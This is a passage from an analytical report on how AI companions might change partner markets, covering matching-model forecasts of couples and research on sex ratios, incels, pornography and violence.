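No study has measured how much a companion improves single life, so the 0.2 is a guess. In the model, an improvement of 0.2 corresponds to roughly 18 per cent of single men having a companion, if single men can live with or without one and their tastes for companions vary in the same way as their other tastes.

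That calculation relies on the model's doubtful assumption that a new option draws people away from all the existing options in equal proportion. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026) note in *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility* that it has many drawbacks. If companions appeal mostly to men who would have stayed single anyway, 18 per cent of single men could have one while the number of couples hardly changed.

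G also stays the same if companions improve life in a couple as much as they improve life alone. Many partnered users told Willoughby and colleagues that companions enhanced their human relationships. If these users are right, the number of couples would fall less than in cases B and C.

### Scarce men and more men without partners

When men withdraw, men become scarce among the people looking, as they do after a war, but more men live without a partner, as in a country short of women. A simpler version of case A, in which 100 men withdraw and no women do, makes the comparison exact. G is 2 in every row.

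| | Men in the population | Men looking | Women looking | Couples | Men without a partner | Women without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced market | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 333 | 333 |
| 100 men die in a war | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 631 | 269 | 369 |
| The country has 100 fewer women | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 631 | 369 | 269 |
| 100 men withdraw | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 631 | 369 | 369 |

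Men who are still looking for a partner face the same market whether the other men withdrew or died in a war. In both cases there are 90 of them for every 100 women, and they pair up at the same rate and on the same terms. But the men who withdrew are still alive and single, so 369 men have no partner, the same number as when women are missing. If 100 women withdrew instead, as some young women in Chinese cities may be doing, women would become scarce and 369 women would have no partner.

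A forecaster who borrows from a natural experiment therefore has to decide whether an outcome depends on how many people are looking for a partner or on how many don't have one. Competition for partners and the terms on which people pair should depend on how many are looking, so for those outcomes evidence from wars is the closer guide to what happens when men withdraw. The number of people who live alone or have no children should depend on how many don't have a partner. The effect on violence is less clear. If men fight because they are competing for women, withdrawal should reduce violence, but if living without a partner itself makes men more violent, withdrawal could increase it. These links are inferences, because, as Schacht and colleagues noted, researchers still understand little about how the effects of the adult and operational sex ratios differ.

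US data give some support to the prediction that the numbers of men and women without partners rise together. *Disengaged* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) uses census survey data on people aged 21 to 30 who had no college degree and were not enrolled in school. Between 2005–07 and 2015–19, the married share fell from 31.7 to 21.1 per cent among men and from 41.4 to 30.0 per cent among women. These people could marry outside their own age and education group, so the two falls did not have to be so similar. A forecaster cannot infer from the number of singles which sex withdrew, because that number would rise for both sexes whichever had lost interest.

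### How far to trust the rule

Siow describes how he, Brandt and Vogel tested the Choo and Siow rule in the Chinese province of Sichuan, where the famine of 1959 to 1961 cut the number of births. Men there usually married women about three years younger, so when the small famine generation grew up, some age groups had too many partners of the usual age and others too few. They fitted the rule to the 1982 census and used it to predict marriage rates in 1990. They did the same with demographers' standard rule, which often predicted that more than 100 per cent of an age group would marry, because it doesn't limit marriages to the number of people available.

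The Choo and Siow rule gave sensible marriage rates, and those for women were close to the real ones. Famine-born men married less than the rule predicted. Siow attributes this to hunger having damaged their health and made them less attractive as husbands. That is plausible, but a lower G can explain any shortfall after the event. Choo and Siow point out that their rule will fit any set of marriages observed at one time, but a forecaster has to choose G in advance.

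The plain Choo and Siow rule fails the harder test of comparing many markets. Mourifié and Siow (2015), in *Cohabitation versus marriage*, applied several matching rules to marriage and cohabitation in US states from 1990 to 2010, for women aged 26 to 30 and men aged 28 to 32. They rejected the Choo and Siow rule and two rivals, but not a version with peer effects, in which the value of a relationship depends on what other people of the same kind are doing. The published version, *The Cobb-Douglas Marriage Matching Function* (2021), reports that marriage rates rose with population growth within states, whereas cohabitation rates did not. The plain rule can't explain the rise in marriage rates, because under it doubling the number of people doubles the number of couples and leaves rates unchanged.

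If peers influence whether people look for a partner, withdrawal could lead to more withdrawal, because each person who stops looking makes marriage a little less normal for their friends. The three cases would then understate the fall in couples. One of the rejected rules gives a sense of the possible error. It drops the square root, so people in a larger market find partners more easily. Starting from the same 667 couples, it gives 602 in case A, while the Choo and Siow rule gives 613. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would withdraw.

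Chiappori and colleagues examined a different weakness, the rule's assumption that a person's private tastes concern types of partner, never particular individuals. Under this assumption, if 1,000 graduate men married 1,000 graduate women, they could all swap spouses within the group and nobody would mind. Real people do care which individual they marry, but in simulations the estimates held up surprisingly well unless those tastes were very strong. The errors mattered more when one side of the market was much larger than the other. The rule is therefore safer for a ratio of 96, as in case A, than for a city or an age group where one sex greatly outnumbers the other.

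### What the rule leaves out

The simple version treats all men as alike, so it can't show how much depends on who withdraws. Suppose women find 500 of the 1,000 men more attractive as partners, and 400 of those men pair up, compared with 267 of the other 500. If 100 men withdraw, the operational sex ratio is 90 whichever group they come from, but the rule gives 27 fewer couples if they are all from the less sought-after group, 38 fewer if 50 are from each group, and 50 fewer if they are all from the more sought-after group.

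The Institute for Family Studies' *AI Lovers Are Coming But We Don't Have to Accept Them* gives some reason to expect the smaller effect. It reports that 80 per cent of unpartnered young adults earning $100,000 or more opposed AI boyfriends and girlfriends or felt uncomfortable with them, compared with 64 per cent of those earning under $40,000. If attitudes predict behaviour, poorer people will withdraw from the partner market more often, and poorer men are often less sought after as husbands. But lower earners were also more likely to see AI as a destructive force, so their weaker opposition may reflect resignation more than enthusiasm.

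Education divides the market further. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the United States has about as many men as women, but women have recently made up almost 60 per cent of undergraduates, while many men without a degree have struggled to earn a living. If those men withdrew from the market, the women who might have married them would be affected most. Graduate women would be affected less, and only through the spillovers that the full version of the rule allows.

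The rule also treats looking for a partner as all or nothing, when many users may look less without stopping. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used time diaries to find that young single men without a degree spent 34 more minutes a day on solitary screen leisure in 2015–19 than in 2003–07, and 20 fewer minutes with friends. Most of them probably never decided to stop looking, but they had fewer chances to meet anyone. The diaries predate today's companions, but companions could take up time in the same way. Two hundred men who each look half as hard may affect the partner market about as much as 100 who stop looking, though nobody has measured this.

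Choo and Siow assume that finding a partner takes no time and that everyone has the same information. *Learning in the Marriage Market* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2022) models people who have to date to find out whether they suit each other. When they can meet alternatives more quickly, they date each person for less time and date more people before marrying. A companion might have a similar effect by making it less unpleasant to be single again. That would not necessarily be bad for other people, because couples in the model date for longer than is best for everyone. They ignore the other singles who can't meet them in the meantime.

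Companions may also change what people want from a partner. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, participants tended to compare real partners with the idealised standard set by their AI. Some also thought they should be faithful to the AI. One said that being involved with both an AI and a human was disrespectful to the AI, and planned to end the AI relationship on meeting someone. Higher standards lower the gain from being in a couple, so G would fall by more than it would from the improvement in single life alone. People who insist on exclusivity would leave the partner market for as long as the AI relationship lasts, even if they still hoped to marry.

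Research on earlier technology suggests that changes in what people want can outweigh changes in how easily they meet. *Communication Technology Advances and Consequences* (Moriya, 2025) compares the US high school class of 1972 with a generation that came of age with online dating. The younger group met partners more efficiently but could expect to gain less from searching for a relationship, mainly because preferences had changed. Moriya fixes the value of single life at zero for both generations, so an improvement in single life would look like a weaker preference for relationships. Case C has the same ambiguity, because the gain from entering the partner market falls by 0.13 units while everyone is better off by 0.07.

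Case A also leaves out time. It shows where a market settles after everyone has chosen, which could take many years, and it ignores people who already have a partner. *Can looser ties sustain marriage* (2026) uses a model in which couples reconsider in every period and stay together only if some division of the benefits leaves both better off than divorcing. In such a model, a companion that improves single life can end existing marriages or change their terms. It also sends divorced people back into the market, where they would replace some of those who had withdrawn.

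None of the three cases applies directly to same-sex couples. People looking for a same-sex partner are both possible partners and rivals to one another, so withdrawal cannot make one side scarce. Withdrawal matters if it makes the market too small for people to find a good match, which is a real risk in a small town. Chiappori and colleagues mention that other economists have extended this family of models to compare same-sex and different-sex marriages, so a forecaster could model the two markets separately.

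Finally, the rule covers only the number of couples, and births also depend on how many children each couple has. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) attributes about 70 per cent of the fall in the number of children per American adult aged 25 to 44 between 2003 and 2024 to fewer people being married, and 30 per cent to married people having fewer children. If companions change how many children couples want, the effect on births could be larger or smaller than the fall in couples suggests.

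## What a surplus or a shortage of men does to violence

When men stop looking for partners, they become scarcer in the dating market, but more of them are left without a partner. Researchers have linked both conditions to violence, but they disagree about whether a shortage of men makes a place more or less violent. A forecaster therefore has to check what each study measured before using its numbers.

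### Two theories with opposite predictions

The surplus-men theory starts from the fact that men, especially young single men, commit most violent crime. In 1985 the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly called this pattern the "young male syndrome" and argued that young men take risks and fight because they are competing for status, resources and partners. If there are more men for each woman, the competition gets harder and more men lose. In 2002 the political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer applied similar reasoning to China and India, where parents' preference for sons had led to a shortage of women. They warned that "bare branches", a Chinese term for men who never marry, could threaten public order.

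The scarce-men theory instead predicts that rivalry is strongest where men are scarce. In *Too many men*, Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder (2014) argued that a man surrounded by rivals would wait a long time for a new partner, so he does better to keep the one he has and help raise their children. Where men are scarce, a man can replace a partner easily, so he has less reason to commit and more to gain from competing for several women. In the 15 small-scale societies they compared, men shared more evenly in fathering children where there were more men, which suggests less competition. But the margin of error was wide enough that the true relationship could run the other way.

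Marriage records support part of this theory. *Patterns of Family Formation in Response to Sex Ratio Variation* (Schacht and Kramer, 2016) compared 2,800 US counties and found that the share of men who were married was about 0.9 percentage points higher where there were 10 more men per 100 women. If men had been equally willing to marry everywhere, the share would have been lower in those counties, because there were fewer women per man.

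Men who commit to a partner do not necessarily treat her well. Hagen and Scelza, in *Sex ratios and gender norms*, discuss a study in which men were keener on long-term relationships in villages with more men. These men may have been adapting to what women wanted or guarding partners they could not easily replace.

The surplus-men theory is mostly about men who cannot find a partner, and the scarce-men theory is mostly about men who can find several. Both could be true of the same town if a surplus of men led most of them to settle down and the rest to offend more.

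### Arrests in Chinese provinces

*Sex Ratios and Crime* (Edlund, Li and colleagues, 2013) contains the best-known estimate in favour of the surplus-men theory. The study compared 30 Chinese provinces each year from 1988 to 2004. Over that period the number of men per 100 women aged 16 to 25 rose from 102 to 106, and arrests for violent and property crime rose from 3.7 to 6.8 per 10,000 people.

The differences between provinces came largely from the one-child policy, which China launched in 1979 and left provinces to carry out. In an earlier version of the paper, Edlund, Li and colleagues (2007) reported that when a province introduced the policy was unrelated to its economy but depended partly on who its Communist Party secretary was. The party rotated these officials, so the characteristics of the secretary who introduced the policy were unrelated to those of the secretary ten years later.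 A lasting feature of a province is therefore less likely to explain both its surplus of boys and its later crime.

Migration complicates the measurement, because many young men leave home to work but expect to return to marry. The researchers therefore assigned each man the sex ratio of the province where he was born and counted crime where he lived. For a man from Sichuan working in Beijing, they used Sichuan's sex ratio and Beijing's arrests.

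"Sex Ratios and Crime: Evidence from China" estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio at ages 16 to 25 went with a 3.4 per cent rise in arrests. The sex ratio rose by about 4 per cent and arrests by 82.4 per cent, so the surplus of men would account for 16.5 per cent of the increase in arrests (3.4 × 4 ÷ 82.4). This is closer to one-sixth than to the one-seventh given in the paper.

The result depends heavily on what the researchers adjusted for.

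| Adjustments, each added to those above it | Elasticity of arrests to the sex ratio at 16 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Sex ratios of other age groups only | 2.8 |
| Fixed differences between provinces | 2.6 |
| Changes affecting the whole country in a given year | −1.0 |
| Population, income, employment, inequality, urbanisation | −1.2 |
| Welfare and police spending, trade, migration, construction | −1.7 |
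| A separate trend over time for each province | 3.4 |

The researchers defend the last row by arguing that richer provinces attracted migrants and differed in ways the other adjustments missed. This is reasonable, and two checks support it. The sex ratio of young adults had no significant link to arrests for corruption, which older people commit, and the sex ratios of other age groups had no significant effect in the preferred estimate. Still, the headline result depends on one modelling choice, without which the figure is negative. The margin of error around 3.4 also runs from about zero to about 7.

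### What could produce an elasticity of 3.4

Edlund and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a higher sex ratio could raise crime. First, a population with more men has more potential offenders. This can explain an elasticity of at most 0.5, because a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio raises the male share of a balanced population by half a per cent. Second, marriage may restrain men, so that crime rises when fewer of them marry. Third, men who face more rivals may have an incentive to take bigger risks to win a wife.

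The researchers favour the incentive effect. Chinese men married at close to 25 on average, so most men in the age group would have been single anyway, and a shortage of wives could not yet have changed their marital status very much. But the researchers could not test this directly, because they had no data on whether the men arrested were married.

Their model of the incentive effect treats marriage as a lottery. Each man buys "tickets" by investing in something that improves his chances, which might be education, work or crime, and each winner gets one wife. Let z be the value a man places on marrying and u the share of men who end up without a wife. In a large population, the average man's investment works out at

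investment = z × u × ln(1 ÷ u).

With equal numbers of men and women, u is zero and nobody gains by investing. Investment is about 8 per cent of z at 102 men per 100 women and about 16 per cent at 106, so the small rise in China's sex ratio would have roughly doubled men's investment in competing. Investment peaks at about 158 men per 100 women and then falls, because the chance of winning is too small to justify the effort. The model does not cover how much of the investment goes into crime.

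### Prisoners and migrant workers in Shenzhen

*China's Sex Ratio and Crime* (Cameron, Meng and Zhang, 2017) studied individual men to find out how the sex ratio affects crime. It compared 712 inmates of a prison in Shenzhen with 294 men outside it, all of them migrants from the countryside. The men came from 162 prefectures (the administrative level below the province), which had from 100 to 149 men per 100 women of marrying age.

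Men from prefectures with more surplus men were more likely to be in prison. Men from a prefecture with 114 men per 100 women, the sample average, were 0.84 percentage points more likely to be in prison than men from one with 107, roughly the natural ratio at birth. That difference is about a third of the imprisonment rate for male migrants, which the researchers estimated at 2.5 per cent.

The team then tested whether growing up among many boys had changed men's risk-taking and personality. Participants chose repeatedly between a certain 45 yuan and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. For every 10 extra boys per 100 girls in his generation in his home area, a man was 5 percentage points more likely to gamble every time, and men who always gambled were more likely to be inmates. Men from areas with more boys also scored slightly higher on neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and other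 negative emotions. Together, the two traits explained only about 9 per cent of the effect of the sex ratio on imprisonment.

Cameron and colleagues attribute most of the rest to pressure on men to look financially attractive. Brides' families often expect an apartment and a cash gift of around 100,000 yuan. Among unmarried men, an increase of 10 men per 100 women was associated with a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of being in prison, while the effect among married men was not statistically significant. The sex ratio was linked to crimes committed for money, such as theft and drug dealing, but not to violent or sexual crime.

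This pattern fits financial pressure well, but the researchers inferred the pressure without measuring it. Their sample also came from one prison, and a man's chance of being there depends on policing as well as what he did. The result affects how to read the provincial figures, which combine violent and property crime. Property crime made up between 77 and 91 per cent of criminal cases in China from 1981 to 2004, so an elasticity of 3.4 may mostly describe theft.

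### Violence against women in Asia

Two studies in Asia suggest that women are less safe where men outnumber them, contrary to what Cameron and colleagues found for sexual crime. In *The association between uneven sex ratios and violence*, Diamond-Smith and Rudolph (2018) used a United Nations survey of 10,178 men in Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea and Sri Lanka about the violence they had committed. They matched each man to the sex ratio of his region and age group.

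For every 10 extra men per 100 women, men had 59 per cent higher odds of reporting violence against a partner, 80 per cent higher odds of reporting having raped a woman, and 39 per cent higher odds of having been in a fight with a weapon. On average, about 24 per cent of men reported having raped a woman, and an 80 per cent rise in the odds would bring that to about 37 per cent.

Much of this could reflect differences between countries. Of the five countries with published figures, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea had the highest average sex ratios and the highest shares of men reporting rape, at 32 and 62 per cent. Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had the lowest sex ratios and the lowest shares, at 12 and 15 per cent. The researchers adjusted for each man's schooling, poverty, marital status and attitudes to women, but they don't mention adjusting for country. Any other difference between Papua New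 Guinea and Bangladesh, such as men's willingness to admit to rape, could therefore look like an effect of the sex ratio.

*Skewed sex ratios and violence against women in Pakistan* (Campbell, Pracha and Mace, 2025) studied press reports of honour killings, in which the killer claims to be defending a family's reputation. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan had collected 8,312 cases in four provinces between 2015 and 2022. Because journalists cover some districts far better than others, the researchers compared killings of women by blood relatives with killings by husbands, in-laws, neighbours and other non-relatives, rather than comparing the number of killings. They assumed that the press misses both kinds about equally.

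Where there were about 6.5 more men per 100 women, the odds that a woman's killer was a non-relative were 26 per cent higher. The researchers suggest that men guard their wives more violently when wives are hard to replace. They had also expected relatives to kill fewer women where women were scarce, because a daughter who can marry well is valuable to her family, but they found no sign of that.

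This result compares one kind of killing with another, so it does not show that more women die where there is a surplus of men. Many of the districts with the most men are also cities that attract male workers, some of whom have wives at home. Campbell and colleagues warn against reading the link as causal, since poverty could explain part of it.

### Where men are scarce

Research in the United States has often found the opposite. Schacht, Tharp and Smith (2016) compared US counties on homicide, aggravated assault, rape, other sex offences and prostitution, and found less crime and violence where there were more men. Across countries, Barber (2011) also found more murders, rapes and assaults where men were relatively scarce, in *Marriage Markets and Mating Aggression Help Explain Societal Differences in Violent Crime*.

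These findings fit the scarce-men theory, but violence can also cause a shortage of men. Schacht and colleagues note in their 2022 review that where men are scarce in US cities, it is partly because so many are in prison or have died. A county with a high murder rate loses men to both prison and death, so researchers would find more violence where men are scarce even if scarcity had no effect on how men behave.

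### Convict settlement in Australia

Australia's colonial history avoids much of this problem. Britain transported 132,308 men and 24,960 women there between 1787 and 1868, and the authorities assigned convicts according to the need for labour, so violent men could not choose to settle together. *Men. Male-biased sex ratios and masculinity norms* (Baranov, De Haas and Grosjean, 2023) relies on this assignment.

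Areas where male convicts most outnumbered female convicts remain more violent today. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in the convict sex ratio goes with 8.8 per cent more assaults and 12.8 per cent more sexual assaults. Non-violent crime does not vary with the ratio. A concentration of hardened criminals is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers adjusted for the number of convicts and point out that Britain had transported most of them for minor property offences.

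The researchers propose that competition among men produced norms of toughness, which parents and peers then passed on. They found that boys, but not girls, are more likely to be bullied at school in areas that once had a surplus of men. A larger share of men from these areas also served in the First World War. If the researchers are right, a surplus of men can make a place more violent long after the surplus has gone. That would limit how much withdrawal from dating could affect violence within twenty years, since a change in the number of men looking for partners would not quickly change the norms they grew up with.

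The Australian and Chinese results both support the surplus-men theory, but for different types of crime. In Australia the effect appears in violent crime but not in other crime, while in Shenzhen it appears in financially rewarding crimes but not in violence. Men may compete in whichever way their society rewards. A Chinese groom needs money for an apartment, whereas an Australian settler may have gained more from a reputation for fighting. This explanation is speculative, and it makes the surplus-men theory harder to disprove.

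### Why the studies conflict

Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder collected 20 studies and reviews of sex ratios and violence. Nine linked more men to more violence, nine to less, and two found a mixed pattern or none. The results differ systematically by setting.

| Setting | More violence where there are more men | Less violence where there are more men | Mixed or no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between countries | 0 | 6 | 0 |
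| Statistical studies of India or China | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical studies of the United States | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Historical reviews and small-scale societies | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These studies disagree partly because they counted different things as violence. All three American studies that found more violence where there were more men measured men's violence against their partners or the killing of women. Of the two that found less, one measured rape and the other measured murder and robbery. Men guarding their partners could explain why the first kind of violence rises when there are more men, and men pursuing many women could explain why the second kind rises when there are fewer. A study that adds all of these crimes together may find no relationship.

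Schacht and colleagues add in their 2022 review that much violence is unrelated to finding a partner. Drug use and economic inequality also cause it, and both vary between places. Police records are also incomplete, especially for violence at home.

Results can also depend on whether a study compares places or individuals. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. If countries with more men have less murder, it does not follow that a man is less likely to kill when he has more rivals, because those countries may also have stronger police forces or less inequality. Filser, Barclay and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem using records of 758,498 people in the Stockholm area from 1990 to 2003. Municipalities with more men had lower average rates of violent crime, but when the researchers followed individuals and adjusted for their circumstances,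 men in those municipalities were more likely to commit violent crime.

The individual results match the surplus-men theory in some detail. The link between a surplus of men and violence held for men's violence against other men but not against women, and for childless men but not for fathers. But non-violent crime was also higher in municipalities with more men, among women as well as men. Competition for wives does not explain why women would commit more of it, so some unmeasured feature of these places probably accounts for part of the link with violence. Filser and colleagues doubt that the link is causal.

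The evidence leans towards the surplus-men theory where women are scarce from birth, as in China, or because of an official decision, as in colonial Australia. In both cases researchers have some reason to think violence did not cause the imbalance. The evidence is much weaker for markets near balance, where most forecasts for the United States start.

### Why case A does not mean 14 per cent less crime

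In case A, 100 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women withdraw, which lowers the operational sex ratio by about 4 per cent. Multiplying that by 3.4 gives about 14 per cent less crime. A forecaster should not use the 14 per cent figure, even if the 3.4 is exactly right for China.

Edlund and colleagues measured the effect of having more men than women in the population. Extra men increase both the competition for wives and the number of men who will stay unmarried, and the 3.4 figure combines the two effects. In case A, fewer men compete, but the number without a partner rises from 333 to 387, or by 16 per cent. If the Chinese effect came from men staying unmarried, withdrawal would increase crime by adding to their number.

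If men without a partner offend at twice the rate of men with one, and withdrawal changes nothing else about a man, crime by men would rise by 4 per cent in case A. If unpartnered men instead committed all crime by men, it would rise by 16 per cent. Both offending rates are assumptions, and there is little evidence on how far being unpartnered makes men violent. *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (2025), a study of societies where some men have several wives, found that researchers had not examined the link well, although many people take it for granted.

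The competition effect may also be smaller than the multiplication implies. In the lottery model, men gain nothing by competing when there are at least as many women as men. Case A starts at 100 men per 100 women and falls to 96, so the model predicts no change. In real markets, some men compete even when the numbers are balanced, but the Chinese data don't show what happens when the ratio drops below 100. The provinces in the study averaged 102 young men per 100 young women and rarely fell far below balance.

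The result is different if the market starts with a surplus of men. Suppose there are 106 men and 100 women and, as in the lottery model, every woman marries. If four men withdraw, the other 102 compete for 100 wives, and each invests half as much in competing. Six men still end up single, because the four who withdrew take the place of four who would have lost. In this case the surplus-men theory does predict less crime, and most of the reduction would probably be in theft and drug dealing, as in Shenzhen. The prediction fails if some women would rather stay single than marry the men who remain.

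### Withdrawal by men and withdrawal by women

Each theory gives different answers depending on which sex withdraws. The table assumes that the market starts near balance.

| Proposed cause of violence | If men withdraw | If women withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Men compete harder when women are scarce | Less or no change | More |
| Men without a partner offend more | More | More |
| Scarce men commit less and compete for several women | More | Less |
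| Men guard partners who are hard to replace | Less violence against partners | More violence against partners |

The surplus-men theory covers the first two rows. It predicts more harm when women withdraw, because competition among men increases and more men are left single. Its predictions conflict when men withdraw. Someone who accepts that theory should therefore expect more harm from 100 women withdrawing than from 100 men. The scarce-men theory implies the reverse, because when men withdraw, those who remain can find new partners more easily and have less reason to commit.

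Partner violence needs a separate calculation, because it depends on how many couples there are. Case A has 54 fewer couples than the starting point, a fall of 8 per cent. If the rate of violence per couple stayed the same, the number of women suffering it would also fall by 8 per cent. But the rate might change. Campbell and colleagues note that previous abuse and estrangement are the two main risk factors for the killing of women by their partners. If companions led more people to leave a relationship, some women could face greater danger when they separated, even as fewer lived with a violent man. No study of companion users has measured this.

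Women's withdrawal should do less harm among educated people in Chinese cities, where single women outnumber single men, than in a rural county that is already short of women. In such a county, even a few women withdrawing would increase competition and the number of men who never marry.

It also matters which men stop looking for a partner. In Stockholm, a surplus of men was linked to violence only among childless men, and in Shenzhen the link with crime was strongest among unmarried men. Men like these may be the most likely to stop looking. Almost all of the studies' data predate today's AI companions, so they cannot show whether a man who gives up and has a companion behaves like one who is still competing, one who has lost, or neither.

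## Whether a simulated partner makes men less violent

AI companions could reduce violence by calming unpartnered men, even if more men withdraw from dating and stay single. They could instead make the men who withdraw more dangerous by encouraging contempt for women or making refusal harder to accept. Researchers have argued for both effects, but nobody has tested either by following companion users over time. Most of the evidence therefore concerns earlier substitutes such as pornography, films and games.

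### The male sedation hypothesis

The evolutionary psychologists Costello and Buss (2023) report in *Why isn't There More Incel Violence?* that violence did not rise as more young men went without sex. It should have risen if young men take risks and fight to win partners, as the young male syndrome implies. Costello and Buss suggest that online worlds have pacified these men, an idea already known in the popular media as the male sedation hypothesis.

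Costello and Buss reason that a man has less urge to fight rivals or take risks to impress women when he feels that he is already succeeding. Pornography may give him what they call "counterfeit fitness cues", false signs that he is sexually successful, with less anxiety than dating. Video games may satisfy his wish for status in a similar way.

On this reasoning, AI companions should calm men more than pornography does, because they also simulate being wanted. *Study explores how virtual "girlfriend experiences" tap evolved relationship motivations* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a review in which Popelka, Bianchi and Lemaitre argue that companions let people have something like a relationship without rejection, conflict or compromise, but stress that direct evidence is still limited.

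Costello and Buss call their hypothesis "speculative". Their article is a commentary with no new data, and they acknowledge that other causes may contribute, such as pollutants that lower testosterone. The trend they try to explain is also weak evidence for any one cause. Policing, drinking and the age of the population all affect crime, so violence could have stayed low while sexlessness rose even if pornography had no effect. A proper test would compare men, or places, with different access to the substitute.

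Costello and Buss argue that most men who commit sexual violence are already sexually successful and have the status to get away with it. They also mention studies in which sexual assault fell as pornography became more common, which they see as a possible sign of sedation. If they are right about who offends, calming men who have no partner could explain little of that fall.

### How violent incels are

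Costello and Buss mainly had in mind incels, or "involuntary celibates", members of an online subculture of men who define themselves by being unable to find a partner. Estimates of the number of incels in the United States range from about 40,000 to hundreds of thousands. The main forum had about 20,000 active users in 2023. Costello and Acerbi (2026) estimated that the largest forum had around 30,000 active members worldwide, many of them probably journalists, researchers or other observers.

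Costello and Buss report that incels had killed about 59 people worldwide, and Costello and Acerbi give about 50. Both papers cite the same 2020 article for the figure, so the difference does not show a decline, and neither figure can include later deaths. The papers also compare incels with Boko Haram, an Islamist group of about 15,000 members that has killed an estimated 350,000 people. The comparison shows that incels are not an insurgent army, but a forecaster needs to know whether they are more violent than other young men. The death toll is not enough to determine that, because it leaves out any ordinary assaults that incels commit, and because the rate of killing per incel would be ten times higher if there were 40,000 incels than if there were 400,000.

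The evidence from surveys and forum posts is similarly mixed. Costello and Buss cite a survey of 274 incels in which 80 per cent completely rejected violence. They also cite an analysis in which 1.39 per cent of incel posts justified violence, a lower share than in two of the three other kinds of forum examined. In another survey, 13.6 per cent of incels reported some willingness to rape if they could get away with it. In four studies of men in general, published between 1981 and 2022, the figure ranged from about 19 to 35 per cent.

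The 13.6 per cent figure may be too low. The researchers who produced it worked with the administrator of the main incel forum, who was also a co-author. *The Dual Pathways Hypothesis of Incel Harm* (Costello, Whittaker and Thomas, 2025) notes that this practice has raised concerns about collusion. Forum members who know that governments regard them as a terrorist threat also have a reason to look harmless.

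Costello and colleagues also relied on the administrator to circulate their survey, but gave him no say in its design. After removing 103 duplicate or unsuitable responses, they had a sample of 561 incels in the United States and Britain, with an average age of 26. A quarter thought violence against people who harm incels was sometimes or often justified. Some may have been thinking of self-defence, and the researchers did not ask other men the same question. Compared with earlier samples from the general population, incels were more hostile towards women, more accepting of myths about rape, and more prone to angry brooding and planning revenge. They were less likely to take their anger out on people who had not caused it.

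Blake and Brooks take the danger more seriously in *Societies Should Not Ignore Their Incel Problem*, because incels commonly advocate violence towards women and their anger can make them easier to radicalise. The disagreement is partly about what to count as dangerous, since few incels have killed anyone but many hold attitudes that researchers have linked to sexual and domestic violence.

### Two routes to harmful attitudes

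Costello and colleagues found that incels reached harmful attitudes by two routes. One group had "dark triad" traits (psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness) and right-wing political views. The other had autistic traits, thought they had little appeal to women, and had been bullied or abused, all of which went with poor mental health. In the statistical model, poor mental health and belief in incel ideology each predicted harmful attitudes about twice as strongly as time spent with other incels did. When the researchers added personality and experience to the model, dark triad traits had the clearest link to harmful attitudes.

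About 39 per cent of the sample scored at or above the threshold for moderately severe depression, and 22 per cent had suicidal thoughts nearly every day. Almost half gave the loneliest possible answer to all three questions about loneliness. Costello and Buss had already concluded that extreme inceldom looks more like suicidality than like violence towards others.

If companions changed these men's attitudes, they would probably do so by relieving some of their loneliness, since a companion has no obvious way to reduce psychopathy or a readiness to manipulate people. This is an inference from a single survey of attitudes, which cannot show that loneliness causes hostility or that relieving it would reduce violence.

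Depression and fatalism, as well as sedation, could explain incels' low rate of killing. Half of the sample lived with parents or grandparents, and a depressed man who stays at home has few chances to get into a fight. Forum members also accept the "black pill", the belief that nothing can improve their prospects, and they discourage one another from dating. Some forums even ban men who report romantic success. Many incels have therefore already given up competing for partners, even without an AI companion. All three explanations predict little violence, but only sedation predicts that violence would increase if the substitutes disappeared.

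### Where people use incel language

Rob Brooks, the author of *Artificial Intimacy*, and two colleagues tested whether incel activity depends on the local partner market (Brooks, Russo-Batterham and Blake, 2022, *Incel Activity on Social Media Linked to Local Mating Ecology*). They started with 4 billion Twitter posts from 2012 to 2018 and could place 321 million of them in 582 commuting zones, areas in which people live and work, across the continental United States. They then looked for words that only incels tend to use, and separately for posts about incels.

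Both kinds of post were more common where men outnumbered women, few women were single, incomes were unequal, and women earned nearly as much as men. In such places, an average man has more rivals and is less likely to earn more than the women he meets. The pattern supports the idea that incel grievances come partly from these conditions, not just from what men read online.

Of the 321 million posts, only 3,649 used incel words, or about six per commuting zone over seven years, and some of the 3,745 posts about incels may have come from critics. The researchers measured language, not violence. They described their findings as preliminary and correlational, according to PsyPost (2022), and the results may not hold outside the United States.

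Even a noticeable change in the ratio of men to women may also have little effect on the number of men who go without sex. *Life without sex*, a study using data from the UK Biobank health project, found that male sexlessness was more common in areas with fewer women, but the correlation was only 0.07, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in male sexlessness.

How often a man is rejected may matter more to him than the local sex ratio. *Involuntary Celibacy*, a review of research on incels, describes a study of dating apps in which incels matched with 4.5 per cent of people and other men with about a third. Incels got no reply from 75 per cent of their matches, nearly twice the rate for other men. An AI companion always replies, so it may especially appeal to men with this experience.

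### Pornography and broadband

The spread of broadband gave economists a way to test whether online substitutes reduce sexual offences. Two of the best-designed studies reached different results.

Because funding was limited, a public programme in Norway brought broadband to different places at different times between 2000 and 2008. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, used this staggered expansion to isolate differences in internet use that were unlikely to result from local crime. Greater internet use led to substantially more reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. Rape accounted for most of the increase, and child abuse did not change.

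More recorded crime does not necessarily mean that pornography made men more violent. In the working paper, Bhuller and colleagues point out that the internet may make people more likely to report offences and may help offenders and victims meet. Only an increase in men's inclination to offend would count directly against sedation.

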